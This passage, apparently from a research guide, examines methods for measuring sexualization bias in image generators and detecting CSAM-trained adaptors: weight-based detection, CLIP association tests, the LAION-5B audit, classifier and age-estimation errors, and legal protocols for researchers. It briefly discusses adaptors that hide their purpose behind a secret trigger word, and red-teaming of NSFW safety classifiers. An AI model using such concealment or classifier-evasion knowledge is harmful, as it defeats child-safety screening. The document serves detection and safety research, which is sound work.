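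Another concern is that the CSAM adaptors came from different sources than the others. If their makers used different software or settings, the classifier could have learned to recognize those differences instead of the content. The team had checked for this problem in an earlier experiment, training 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, Gaussian probing could hardly distinguish adaptors trained on two different collections of ordinary pictures, but it easily distinguished ordinary from pornographic ones. This suggests that the method responds mainly to content. With Stable Diffusion XL, it seemed to respond partly to the collection as well, so the concern is more serious for that model.

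Even a low false-alarm rate causes trouble on a large platform. If a share π of uploaded adaptors are specialized for CSAM, the share of flagged adaptors that really are is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

where r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate. Suppose a platform screens 100,000 adaptors, of which 100 are specialized for CSAM. With perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag about 1,100 adaptors, and only 9% of the flags would be correct. At FLUX's 4.21%, only about 2% would be. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate an adaptor, and the investigator still can't settle the question by generating images.

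Zewe writes that the technique determines whether a model can produce CSAM, but the paper defines the task more narrowly, as detecting whether someone trained an adaptor directly on CSAM. An adaptor trained only on adult pornography would not meet that definition, even if a user could combine it with the base model's ability to draw children. Two harmless-looking adaptors that become dangerous when combined would not meet it either. The team has not shown that the technique works on base models and leaves that to future research. A platform can use the technique to find some dangerous adaptors, but not to certify that a model is safe.

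### Reading an adaptor without running it

In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine only the numbers in the adaptor file, without running the model.

An adaptor changes each layer it modifies by adding a matrix ΔW to the layer's weights. In the simplest case,

ΔW = γwaᵀ, so ΔWx = γ(aᵀx)w,

where x is the layer's input. If the input resembles the pattern a, the adaptor pushes the layer's output in the direction w, with a strength set by γ. The pattern a determines when the adaptor acts, while w determines what it adds to the picture. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, recovers w from ΔW whatever the value of γ. Real adaptors add more than one direction per layer, so the team takes the strongest from each layer and gives these to a classifier.

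The team used the age of faces as a stand-in and never used CSAM adaptors. It trained 300 adaptors on synthetic portraits of children, youths or adults. It measured success by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random member of the target group above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

The method identified the age group with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. On a wider test with seven kinds of subject, including birds and textures, Gaussian probing scored slightly higher, 0.986 against 0.976. Using both together raised the AUROC to at least 0.993, so each seems to capture information the other doesn't.

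To check for false alarms, the team ran the age classifier on 627 adaptors that had nothing to do with age, and it did not confidently assign any of them to an age group. When the team trained adaptors on mixtures of adult and child portraits, the classifier's estimate for "child" rose with the share of children, passing the midpoint when children made up about 55% of the portraits. The classifier could therefore label an adaptor trained on a smaller share of children as adult.

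People can also hide an adaptor's purpose so that it appears only when a prompt contains a secret word. For such adaptors, the average AUROC fell to 0.83. It remained 0.96 for children but was only 0.68 for youths. The paper compares these figures with a "chance floor" of 0.33, which is the chance of guessing correctly among three equally common groups. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the result for youths is weaker than the comparison suggests. This is a serious limitation because people also find the ages of older teenagers hardest to judge.

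This classifier detects whether an adaptor draws children, not whether it draws sexual images of them, so it would flag an adaptor that a parent trained on family photographs as readily as an offender's. Africa and colleagues acknowledge that success on harmless adaptors doesn't guarantee success on CSAM adaptors, which combine children with sexual content. Gaussian probing has stronger evidence on this point because its developers tested it on real CSAM adaptors.

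Platforms need some way to check an adaptor without relying only on its description. One study examined 63,288 adaptors on a large hosting site and found detailed training records for only 21%. Uploaders can also write misleading descriptions.

### How the embedding association test works

Neither way of screening adaptors can show whether a model treats girls and boys differently. The embedding association test can compare two groups by measuring which of two sets of phrases a model associates more closely with each group's pictures. It uses CLIP's embedding space, where matching pictures and phrases have high cosine similarity.

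For a picture w and two sets of phrases, A and B, the association is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B.

If a picture has an average similarity of 0.25 to the phrases in A and 0.20 to those in B, then s is 0.05. The test compares two sets of pictures, X and Y, by calculating

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together.

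Suppose X contains two pictures that score 0.05 and 0.03, and Y contains two that score 0.01 and −0.01. The means are 0.04 and 0, so the numerator is 0.04. The four scores have a standard deviation of about 0.0258, which makes d about 1.55. (Dividing by the number of pictures when calculating the standard deviation, instead of by one fewer, gives 1.79. With 40 pictures the choice changes d by only about 1%.)

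By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If X and Y contain equal numbers of pictures, d cannot exceed 2.

A large d means the two sets of pictures differ consistently, but the difference may still be small. If all four scores in the example were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.55. A study should therefore also report the average similarities, to show how large the difference is.

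### What CLIP associates with photographs of women

Wolfe and colleagues used this test on nine CLIP models before they generated any images. They used photographs from a psychology database that showed ten white women from the waist up, in a black shirt or a bra, expressing anger, sadness or happiness. Set A contained phrases that named the emotion, such as "angry person", and set B contained the same phrases without the emotion word. A positive d means CLIP associated the emotion more with the fully clothed women.

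A second group of tests compared photographs from Google Images of female and male scientists, doctors and business leaders, 20 of each. The phrases in set A described a person as a sexual partner, and those in set B named professions. A positive d means that, relative to the professions, CLIP associated the sexual phrases more with the women than with the men.

The table gives d for the two CLIP models used by the generators in the 2022 experiment on girls and boys. The first three rows cover strongly expressed emotions. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

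| Test | CLIP used in VQGAN-CLIP | CLIP used in Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Models with a significant positive d, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and anger | 1.09† | 0.26 | 7 |
| Clothing and sadness | 0.95† | 0.33 | 5 |
| Clothing and happiness | 0.22 | −1.08† | 2 |
| Sex and science | 0.60† | −0.07 | 3 |
| Sex and medicine | 0.37 | 1.11† | 7 |
| Sex and business | 1.03† | 0.68† | 8 |

The evidence is strongest for anger and business, and weak for happiness and science. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that CLIP may treat happiness as the default because happy faces are so common in web photographs.

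Similarly, a captioning program built on CLIP used words for emotions less than half as often for the partly clothed women as for the same women fully clothed. This could be objectification, or it could be that captions are short and mentioning a bra leaves less room to describe emotion. Photographs of men with and without shirts would help distinguish the two explanations, but the team had no comparable database of men. The results therefore don't show that the effect is specific to women.

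The tests on professions are ambiguous for a different reason. Suppose CLIP gives photographs of women and men the same average similarity to the sexual phrases, 0.18, but gives the men a higher similarity to the professions, 0.28 compared with 0.25. The women's s is then −0.07 and the men's is −0.10, so d is positive even though CLIP associates the women no more closely with sex than the men. A CLIP model that only associates scientists with men could produce this result. Publishing the similarities to A and B separately would show which explanation is right.

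### Why these results do not measure how girls are treated

All the photographs showed adults, and the team couldn't have extended the clothing test to children without using sexualized photographs of them. The tests also measure how CLIP relates a photograph to a phrase, whereas Stable Diffusion generates an image from a phrase and uses only CLIP's text encoder. An association that depends on CLIP's image encoder might therefore never affect Stable Diffusion's output.

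The table gives some reason to doubt that the tests predict what a generator produces. The CLIP model in Stable Diffusion 1.4 showed no significant link between clothing and anger or sadness, yet up to 42% of the generator's images of girls counted as sexualized. VQGAN-CLIP did worse on those tests and in its images, but two generators are too few to establish a relationship between test results and output.

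A text-only version would address the question more directly. X would be ordinary phrases about girls and Y the same phrases about boys, and the researcher would compare both with sexual and neutral words. This would require only the text encoder, which is public for many open models, and would create no images. A positive d would show that the encoder places phrases about girls closer to sexual words, relative to neutral ones, than phrases about boys. That would help locate the source of a bias already found in a generator's images, but it wouldn't measure how often such images appear. A d near zero wouldn't rule out bias in the generator, since the denoising network could have learned the association independently.

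### The search for abuse images in LAION-5B

CLIP and the denoising network learn partly from illegal pictures. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) looked for known abuse images in LAION-5B, the collection from which Stability AI drew Stable Diffusion's training images.

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion captioned links to images, not the images themselves. Stanford's auditors started with entries that software had rated as very likely to be sexual, then used hash matching against lists of known abuse images so that nobody at Stanford had to view the pictures. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can lawfully examine such material, confirmed matches where possible, and the auditors reported what they found to NCMEC in the United States.

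Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known abuse images in training data. The audit listed 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks had confirmed about a thousand of them. The suspected entries make up about one in 1.8 million entries in the dataset.

The true number was probably higher, because hash matching can't find abuse images that no one has yet added to a list, and the audit could not check images that had disappeared from the web. The audit could also have missed abuse images that the software had not rated as sexual.

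An auditor who downloads the pictures runs a legal risk. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset would "absolutely have CSAM" unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it. A university team should therefore work from the links and captions, and leave the images to an organization that is legally allowed to handle them.

LAION, the German nonprofit that maintains the collection, took it offline, saying it was acting "in an abundance of caution", according to Fortune (2023). In August 2024, it released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists of links and fingerprints from the IWF and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. This total isn't directly comparable with the audit's 3,226, which included unconfirmed entries. The cleaned version may still contain abuse images that the lists don't cover.

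Cleaning a dataset doesn't change models already trained on it. Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, was still a popular choice for explicit images when Thiel discussed it on the Moderated Content podcast in early 2024, after LAION had taken the dataset offline.

### From training data to output

The audit established only that LAION-5B listed links to abuse images. For one of those images to affect a generator, its link had to work when the developer downloaded the pictures, and the developer had to include that entry in the training set. Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, was trained on only part of LAION-5B. The image then had to leave a trace in the model, and users' prompts had to bring that trace out.

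The Stanford team thought the images were likely influencing what models could generate. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) went further, reporting that a small selection of abuse images may be enough to create many new ones. That is plausible for an adaptor, which someone can train on a few dozen pictures, but less clear for a base model that learns from billions, unless the same image appears many times. Measuring the effect directly would require training one model with the abuse images and another without them, which would be illegal almost everywhere.

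Removing a few thousand links to abuse images from LAION-5B probably does little to prevent new ones, since a model could still combine what it learns from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography, both of which are far more numerous in the dataset. Removing the links is still worthwhile because the abuse images show real children, and training on them uses those children's abuse again.

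For a study of bias, the captions are more informative than the count of abuse images. A researcher could calculate

P(sexual | "girl") − P(sexual | "boy"),

the share of entries with "girl" in the caption that software rates as sexual, minus the same share for "boy". She would need only the captions and the ratings that come with the dataset, so she would never have to open a link.

Many of the entries for "girl" would show adult women, but they still belong in the measurement because a generator learns from the word in the caption. Software that too readily rates pictures of women as sexual would distort the result.

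## Checking the classifiers and raters that produce the scores

Image scores depend on both the generator and the scorer, whether the scorer is software or a person. A scorer that makes more mistakes about girls than about boys can create a false gap between their scores or hide a real one.

Let t be the share of a group's images that are really sexualized, meaning that a careful panel of people would say so. If the scorer catches a share s of those images and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the reported rate is

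p = ts + (1 − t)f.

If s and f are the same for girls and boys, the reported gap equals the true gap multiplied by s − f. It is too small, but it points the right way. If they differ, the reported gap can be badly wrong, as in these invented cases:

| Invented case | True rate | Sexualized images caught | Other images wrongly flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real gap, girls | 10% | 90% | 10% | 18% |
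| No real gap, boys | 10% | 90% | 1% | 9.9% |
| Real gap, girls | 20% | 50% | 1% | 10.8% |
| Real gap, boys | 10% | 90% | 1% | 9.9% |

### False alarms on women

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three classifiers on about 22,700 ordinary photographs of people from two public collections, MSCOCO and Google Conceptual Captions (GCC). The team treated all the photographs as harmless, so every flag counted as a false alarm.

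The first classifier sorts images into the same five categories as the classifier in the 2022 experiment on girls and boys. LAION supplies the second, which works from CLIP embeddings. The third is the safety filter in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which compares an image's CLIP embedding with 17 undisclosed concepts.

| Share wrongly flagged | Women, GCC | Men, GCC | Women, MSCOCO | Men, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
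| Five-category classifier | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| LAION's classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

If a generator sexualized nobody and its pictures resembled those in GCC, LAION's classifier would still produce a gap of about 18 percentage points between women and men.

The actual false-alarm rate may be somewhat lower, because GCC consists of loosely filtered web images, some of which the team describes as having a more sexually explicit tone. But LAION's classifier also flagged women about six times as often as men in MSCOCO, where explicit content is a less plausible explanation for the gap.

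To some extent, these classifiers detect women. The audit also looked at which parts of a picture triggered the flags, and all three classifiers responded to women's faces and to people eating. In one photograph, LAION's classifier reacted to a woman's face although the man beside her showed much more skin. The classifiers flagged few men, and many of those looked feminine or gender-nonconforming.

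Leu and colleagues counted an image only if its pornography score exceeded 0.7, whereas the 2022 team also counted the "sexy" and "hentai" categories. The wider rule probably produces more false alarms, so the 1.2% for the five-category classifier is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate in the 2022 experiment.

All three classifiers also flagged people with lighter skin more often. In GCC, LAION's classifier flagged 8.4% of people with lighter skin and 1.9% of people with darker skin. GCC had about eight times as many images of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people, which is a reason for caution about this result, according to the audit. If the result holds, a study using that classifier could understate how much a generator sexualizes Black girls compared with White girls.

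LAION's classifier is still in use. NVIDIA's documentation page *image.classifiers.nsfw* describes it as part of a toolkit for preparing training data. The classifier relies on CLIP, which makes it an awkward choice for testing generators that also rely on CLIP, because an association in CLIP between women and sexual language could affect both the picture and its score.

### Newer classifiers and other measures

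Abdel Magid and colleagues used a more recent classifier from Freepik, which sorts images into four levels: neutral, low, medium and high. They report that it is more accurate than other public detectors, especially on synthetic images. But a classifier can be more accurate overall and still make more errors on images of one sex than the other. Its developers trained it on 100,000 synthetically labeled images, so it could have inherited any bias in the labels.

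The same team measured exposed skin separately. Software divided each person into regions, and the score was

skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothes + hair),

with each region measured in pixels. The team left facial skin out of the numerator so that close-up portraits wouldn't score high. This measure doesn't depend on what a classifier learned from pornography, but it has its own bias. A boy in swimming trunks scores higher than a girl in a one-piece swimsuit, even if neither picture is sexualized. A gap that appears in both the classifier's scores and the skin measure is more convincing than a gap in one of them.

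Artistic style can also affect the scores. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three NSFW classifiers on artistic nudity and found gender and stylistic biases. The classifiers had trouble telling art from pornography from the images alone, even after further training. If one generator draws girls as paintings and another draws them as photographs, part of the difference in their scores may come from the style.

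The paper proposes using text along with the image. That may help a platform moderate art, but it would undermine a study of bias, because the text that goes with a generated image is its prompt, which contains the word "girl" or "boy".

### What nobody can easily test on children

A classifier that learned to recognize sexual content from pictures of adults may miss it in pictures of children, whose bodies and proportions are different. It may also flag harmless pictures. Leu and colleagues found that many of the children the classifiers wrongly flagged were babies who were undressed or wearing only diapers.

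The five-category classifier wrongly flagged 1.1% of images of children aged 14 or under, LAION's classifier flagged 1.2%, and Stable Diffusion's filter flagged 9.1%. For people aged 15 to 29, the rates were 0.9%, 12.3% and 6.8%. The paper concludes that children had the highest or second-highest rate with every classifier, but in its table they rank third of four age groups with LAION's. The audit had only 745 images of children, and the 1.1% is eight of them. The 15-to-29 band combines older teenagers with adults, so the audit has no separate result for those teenagers, the age group that matters most here.

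The team measured only false alarms. To measure misses, it would have needed a reliable collection of sexual images, and it had ethical concerns about downloading and possessing one, even one showing only adults. Most researchers can't lawfully possess the images needed to run the same test for children. A hotline or police force that can lawfully possess them could run the test and publish only the error rates.

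Knowing the false-alarm rate alone still allows a useful calculation. A classifier can't catch more than all the sexualized images, so s is at most 1, and the formula for the reported rate gives

t ≥ (p − f) / (1 − f).

Suppose a classifier flags 8% of a model's images of girls, and people find that it wrongly flags 3% of comparable ordinary images. Then at least 5.2% of the model's images of girls are sexualized, however many the classifier misses.

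Calculating a minimum gap also requires an upper limit on the rate for boys, which depends on how many sexualized images the classifier misses. If the classifier flags 2% of the boys' images, wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones and catches at least half of the sexualized ones, the true rate for boys is at most about 2%. The gap is then at least 3 percentage points. The one-half figure is a guess, but if a study states it, readers can substitute their own.

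### How accurately software estimates age

NIST regularly tests software that estimates age from faces. The August 2025 update of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 33 algorithms on about 11 million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests.

The table shows the results for five of these algorithms on good-quality photographs of people aged 14 to 17. The average error is the mean absolute error, so it doesn't show whether estimates were too high or too low.

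| Algorithm | Average error, boys (years) | Average error, girls (years) | Boys judged 25 or older | Girls judged 25 or older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Idemia (newer entry) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Yoti (newest entry) | 1.6 | 3.1 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Jumio | 3.0 | 4.8 | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Neurotechnology (newer entry) | 5.6 | 4.9 | 15.7% | 12.5% |

Of the 33 algorithms, 29 had a larger average error for girls than for boys, and 30 classified girls as 25 or older more often than they did boys. A team that uses such software to count apparent minors will therefore tend to miss more girls than boys, which makes the image model look less biased against girls than it is.

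A low average error doesn't prevent this. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* reports that Yoti had the lowest average error for ages 13 to 16 in that summer's round. Yet in the table above, Yoti's newest entry misclassified girls as 25 or older seven times as often as boys.

The accuracy of age estimates falls quickly near 18. Regula's software judged 0.1% of 14-year-olds, 2.4% of 17-year-olds and 12% of 20-year-olds to be 25 or older, which are errors of at least five years. A study that uses 18 as its threshold will misclassify far more people, since an estimate only has to be a year too high to classify a 17-year-old as an adult.

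Errors also vary by region of birth, which NIST uses as a rough substitute for ethnicity. Among 17-year-old girls, 26 of the 33 algorithms judged those born in East Africa to be 25 or older more often than those born in Eastern Europe. Regula's algorithm did so for 7% of the girls born in East Africa and 2% of those born in Eastern Europe, and Innovatrics' newer entry did so for 17% and 2%. Replacing human raters with software would therefore not remove adultification bias from a comparison of Black and White girls.

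The direction of the error can depend on age. In a similar NIST test in 2014, the software tended to underestimate the ages of adult women. If current software still does so, it could count some women in their twenties as minors and some teenage girls as adults. Average error figures don't show this, and Hanaoka (2025) warns in *FATE*, a presentation on the program, that errors can be asymmetric.

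Age estimation software has continued to improve. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in February 2026, ROC's latest algorithm had the lowest average errors for people from West Africa, at 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men. By May, differences between demographic groups were shrinking among the newest algorithms, according to the same publication's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That article gives 1.7% as the lowest rate of young people judged to be 25 or older. Several algorithms already had lower rates in the 2025 tables, so the 2025 and 2026 figures probably come from different photographs or age groups and shouldn't be read as a trend.

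### Why generated faces are harder to check

Most of the photographs NIST uses show a person facing the camera. Its border photographs, taken by webcam, have more varied poses and lower contrast, so they give an idea of how results change when pictures are less uniform. On these, the share of girls that Yoti's newest entry judged to be 25 or older rose from 5.6% to 19.7%.

Expression and glasses also changed the software's age estimates, even within a one-minute video of the same man. If a generator draws girls smiling and boys with neutral faces, the software could estimate different ages for them when they look the same age. The average error varied by algorithm, from 3 to nearly 11 years on almost 2,000 selfies by the artist Noah Kalina.

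NIST tests age-estimation software by comparing each estimate with the person's date of birth. Novikov and colleagues ran two packages on generated faces, and the packages disagreed. Generated people have no true age, so the disagreement could not be settled in the same way. A research team should have several people estimate ages in a sample of its own lawful images, then compare the software's estimates with their median estimate, separately for girls and boys.

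### False alarms in a rare category

As in the screening of adaptors, most flags are wrong when a detector looks for something rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 images show apparent minors. The detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other images:

- 90 of the 100 images of apparent minors are flagged correctly;
- 495 of the 9,900 other images are flagged by mistake;
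- only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are right.

Anyone who reported 585 images of minors would overstate the number almost sixfold. Solving the formula for t corrects this:

t = (p − f) / (s − f) = (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 1%.

The correction gives the right count only because the false-alarm rate is known exactly. An error of half a percentage point in that rate changes the corrected count by more than half. If the team believes the rate is 5%, the corrected count is 158 when the real rate is 5.5% and 42 when it is 4.5%.

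In the same example, the detector's errors alone can create an apparent gap between the sexes. Suppose half of the 10,000 images show girls or women and half show boys or men, with 50 apparent minors in each half. The detector wrongly flags 6% of the female adults and 4% of the male adults, which still averages 5%. It flags 342 images in the female half and 243 in the male half. Anyone relying on the raw flags would conclude that the model produces apparent minors 40% more often when it draws females.

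Where the law lets people view the images, they can correct the count by hand, but they also have to check some of the unflagged ones, as with the Grok images.

### Agreement and bias among human raters

Human judgment is the standard for testing the software, but people disagree too. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. By a common convention, 0.8 or higher is good and anything below 0.667 is too low even for tentative conclusions.

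*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* reports rater agreement (alpha) of 0.765 for skin tone, 0.669 for age range and 0.568 for whether an image was sexualized or contained nudity. The abstract describes agreement as high, which is generous for the 0.568. Random disagreement mostly makes a result less precise. Shared bias is a greater danger, because raters can agree closely and still skew the result.

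All 60 raters used visual social media. The researchers limited the panel to women and non-binary people, partly because perceptions of sexualization depend on a person's own experience. They also expected people to disagree about which clothes are unsuitable for work. Limiting the panel this way is defensible, but the ratings can't be used to tell how men, older people or people outside the United Kingdom would judge the same images.

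Leu and colleagues note that cultures differ over which exposed body parts make an image unsuitable. A classifier trained on one group's labels applies that group's standard by default for everyone who uses it. A study meant to apply internationally should recruit separate panels in several countries and publish each panel's gap, because an average could hide that one panel saw a large gap and another saw none.

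Raters should also not see the prompt. In the beauty study, each image appeared below its prompt, so raters read "woman", "man" or "non-binary person" and the description before judging whether the image was sexualized. Their expectations could have affected the scores. Hiding the prompt is easy, though raters will usually still see the person's apparent gender.

The 192 raters in the Princeton experiment may have had adultification bias, which hiding the prompt doesn't address. A researcher can estimate this bias by taking ordinary clothed portraits, making a second version of each with a different skin tone, and showing the two versions to different people. Because the pose and clothes are identical, a consistent difference in estimated age comes from the raters. The researcher can subtract that difference from the gap between groups, although changing only skin tone won't capture reactions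 to hair or facial features.

### Multimodal language models as judges

A multimodal language model can take an image and a question about it as input and produce a written answer. Researchers increasingly use such models as cheap raters. AI Forensics, for example, used Gemini to estimate the ages of people in Grok's images. Researchers can give a model a detailed definition of sexualization to apply, while an ordinary classifier sorts images only into the categories its developer chose.

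There is little evidence on how reliable the classifiers are. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (2026) used generative AI to make 36,000 unsafe images in varied contexts, then tested classifiers that included GPT-4o and Gemini. They misclassified between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content. A classifier may, for example, miss a nude person in a group of dressed people. The researchers were looking for failures, so ordinary output might cause fewer misses. The range also doesn't show whether the misses fall equally on women and men, which researchers need to know to measure bias.

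A classifier or rater should be tested on the kind of images it will score, because results on photographs alone would be a poor guide to its performance on a generator's output. *UnsafeBench* (2024) is a useful example. It labels 10,000 images, some photographed and some AI-generated, and compares five conventional classifiers with three built on vision-language models.

A company can update its judge model halfway through a study, so the team should record the model version and rescore some early images at the end. Rewording a question can also change the judge's answers, which the team can test in advance. If the judge refuses to score some images, the team has to report those refusals by group, because the refused images may be the most sexualized ones. An open model on the team's own computer avoids sudden updates, but it still needs the same tests.

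There isn't yet enough published evidence to replace human ratings with a language model's scores. A team can use a model to score a large collection if people have rated a sample and the model's errors are similar for each group.

### Which checks to ask for

**Error rates for each group.** A study should report the share of sexualized images its scorer correctly flags and the share of other images it wrongly flags, separately for girls and boys, and by race and age if it compares those groups. If it can't lawfully measure misses, it should say so and give the lower bound. It should also assign gender from the prompt where it can. Doh and colleagues found that gender-recognition software was less accurate for some combinations of gender and race, so using it to sort the images would add another error that differs by group.

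People who know neither the prompt nor the software's score should rate a sample of lawful images, consisting of clearly adult people and ordinary portraits of children. The sample has to be fairly large and include both images that the software flagged and images that it didn't. If people find 10 false alarms among 200 ordinary images, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 2.7% to 9%. With 50 among 1,000, it runs from 3.8% to 6.5%, which is still wide enough to matter when the true rate is low.

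**Results at several thresholds.** Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff at which an image counts as sexualized. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a four-level classifier rates 30% of girls' images and 18% of boys' at "low" or above, 9% and 4% at "medium" or above, and 0.8% and 0.7% at "high". The gap is 12 points at the first cutoff, 5 at the second and 0.1 at the third. Reporting all three shows that girls' images are more often suggestive than boys', while explicit images are about equally rare for both. A study that reported only one could support a claim of severe bias or of no bias, depending on the cutoff.

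## Running the study: approval, unlawful outputs, storage and publication

Even a study of adults can produce an image that looks like a sexualized child. Before generating anything, a team has to decide who will see the images, where it will keep them and whom it will call if one may be illegal. A good procedure can reduce the legal risk but can't remove it. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that neither England and Wales nor the United States yet gives researchers a widely usable, lawful way to study whether a system can generate CSAM.

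### Choosing the least risky design

Suppose a team with members in Boston and Manchester wants to know whether an openly released image generator sexualizes women more than men. Studying the text encoder or the training captions can't answer that, so the team compares only outputs depicting adults.

Some developers avoid images in their child-safety tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests limited to text that was legal to use for red-teaming. They covered grooming and sextortion, as well as harmless requests, such as parents asking how to recognize grooming. Using only text lowers the legal risk, but it can't show what an image generator produces. Text can also be illegal in some places, since Canada's ban on child pornography covers some written material.

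The Boston–Manchester team wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 2%, which takes about 590 images of each sex. It uses 600, with three neutral wordings at each of four ages, and changes only the word "woman" or "man". Creţu and colleagues also deliberately limited how much data they created, using simulations to balance the amount against statistical power.

The team first considers ages 30, 35, 40 and 45. Under the wider of the earlier estimates for Stable Diffusion, about 1% of women with a stated age of 30 would look under 18. If 10% of the images of women are sexualized, regardless of apparent age, the team has about a 15% chance of getting at least one sexualized image of someone who looks like a minor. Replacing 30 with 50 reduces that chance to below 1%. The true figures could be higher, because large age errors may be more common than the estimate assumes, but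 the change has almost no downside for the study.

### Lawyers, ethics review and terms of service

The team needs legal advice for the United States, England, and any other country where it will have servers or raters. It decides to generate and score everything in Boston and send only the counts to Manchester, because the British test of indecency is broader than the US definition.

The lawyers should say in writing who decides what happens to a suspected illegal image, and whether the university counts as a provider under US reporting law. A university that runs its own email or file storage might be a provider. If so, it would have a duty to report the image, even though the researchers themselves do not.

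An ethics board approves research on people, so in the United States it may have authority over only the raters' part of a study that uses images of synthetic women. Creţu and colleagues, for example, obtained approval for their user study. Approval shows that someone independent examined how the team would treat its raters, but an ethics board can't exempt the team from criminal law.

A commercial generator's terms of service may also forbid the study. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that the terms of several leading AI companies prohibited much independent safety testing and allowed the companies to suspend researchers' accounts. It asked companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. Those promises would cover only research that is already lawful, so a company's permission wouldn't protect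 a tester from prosecution. A team using a commercial product should still get permission in writing, since losing its account halfway through could ruin the comparison. The Boston team avoids that risk by running an open model on its own computer, but it still has to read the model's license.

### Stop rules

The Tech Coalition advises companies to set policies and reporting procedures before testing, in case a test unexpectedly produces illegal content. The team writes these rules into its protocol:

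- If any of 100 ordinary pilot portraits looks under 18 to even one rater, the team raises the stated ages.
- If software flags an image as both sexual and young-looking, generation stops and nobody opens the file.
- If a rater thinks the person in an ordinary picture may be under 18, the picture leaves every rater's queue and the team records the removal.
- If that picture is also suggestive, all rating stops and the team calls its lawyer.

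Without written rules, a worried researcher may naturally ask a colleague to take a look. In the United States, she could lose the statutory defence by doing so.

### Who sees the images and what the team records

Software on an offline computer screens every image first. Suriyakumar and colleagues took a similar precaution with collections labeled as adult pornography, scanning them with Thorn's software to remove any CSAM before training on them.

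One group of raters then sees only cropped heads and estimates ages. The team removes any image that a rater judges to show a minor, and a different group rates the full pictures that remain. Cropping makes the age estimates less accurate, but it keeps people from viewing a suggestive picture before anyone has checked the subject's apparent age. Only two named researchers can open the original files.

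The log contains no pictures. For each image, it records:

- an identifier, the stated age and sex, and the wording used;
- the model version, its settings and the date;
- the software's scores and the raters' labels;
- whether the team kept, removed or deleted the file, and why.

The random seed, the number from which a program produces its starting noise, needs more care because the same seed, prompt and model settings will usually reproduce the same picture. The rule on stored data that a computer can turn into an image might therefore cover it. Mai and colleagues discuss that rule for web links, zip files and model weights, but not for seeds, so it is unclear how a court would treat one. The safest course is never to publish the seed of a suspected illegal image, and to ask a lawyer whether to keep it.

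### Responding to a suspected illegal image

A researcher who encounters a suspected illegal image should:

1. stop generating and rating;
2. leave the file closed, and not copy, photograph or send it, even to a lawyer;
3. write down the time, the file's identifier and how the image came to her attention;
4. call the lawyer named in the protocol the same day and describe what happened;
5. follow the advice of the lawyer or the police about the file;
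6. restart only after the team has changed whatever went wrong.

The researcher's obligations differ from those of an online platform. Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study* explains that US companies must report suspected CSAM on their platforms once they become aware of it, but that no law requires them to search for it.

| | Researcher in the United States | Researcher in the United Kingdom | Online platform in the United States |
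|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | No general federal duty, though state law or university rules may impose one | No general duty | Yes, once it is aware of the material |
| Whom to contact | Lawyer, then the FBI or local police | Solicitor, then the police | NCMEC's CyberTipline |
| What to do with the file | Destroy it promptly, or report it and give the police access; ask the lawyer which | Leave it alone until the solicitor or police advise | Preserve the reported material for a year |

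In the United States, the FBI advises the public to report AI-generated abuse images to NCMEC or to its own complaint center. However, the defence for someone with fewer than three images refers to reporting to a law enforcement agency, and NCMEC is a nonprofit, so a report to NCMEC alone might not be enough for that defence.

In Britain, anyone can report an abuse image found online to the IWF by giving its web address. An image that exists only on a laboratory computer has no web address, so the police are the better contact. An agreement between the Crown Prosecution Service and police chiefs lists what prosecutors consider when someone handles such an image while trying to combat abuse, including how quickly the person reported it and how securely they stored it. The agreement is not a defence, and it was not written with studies of image generators in mind.

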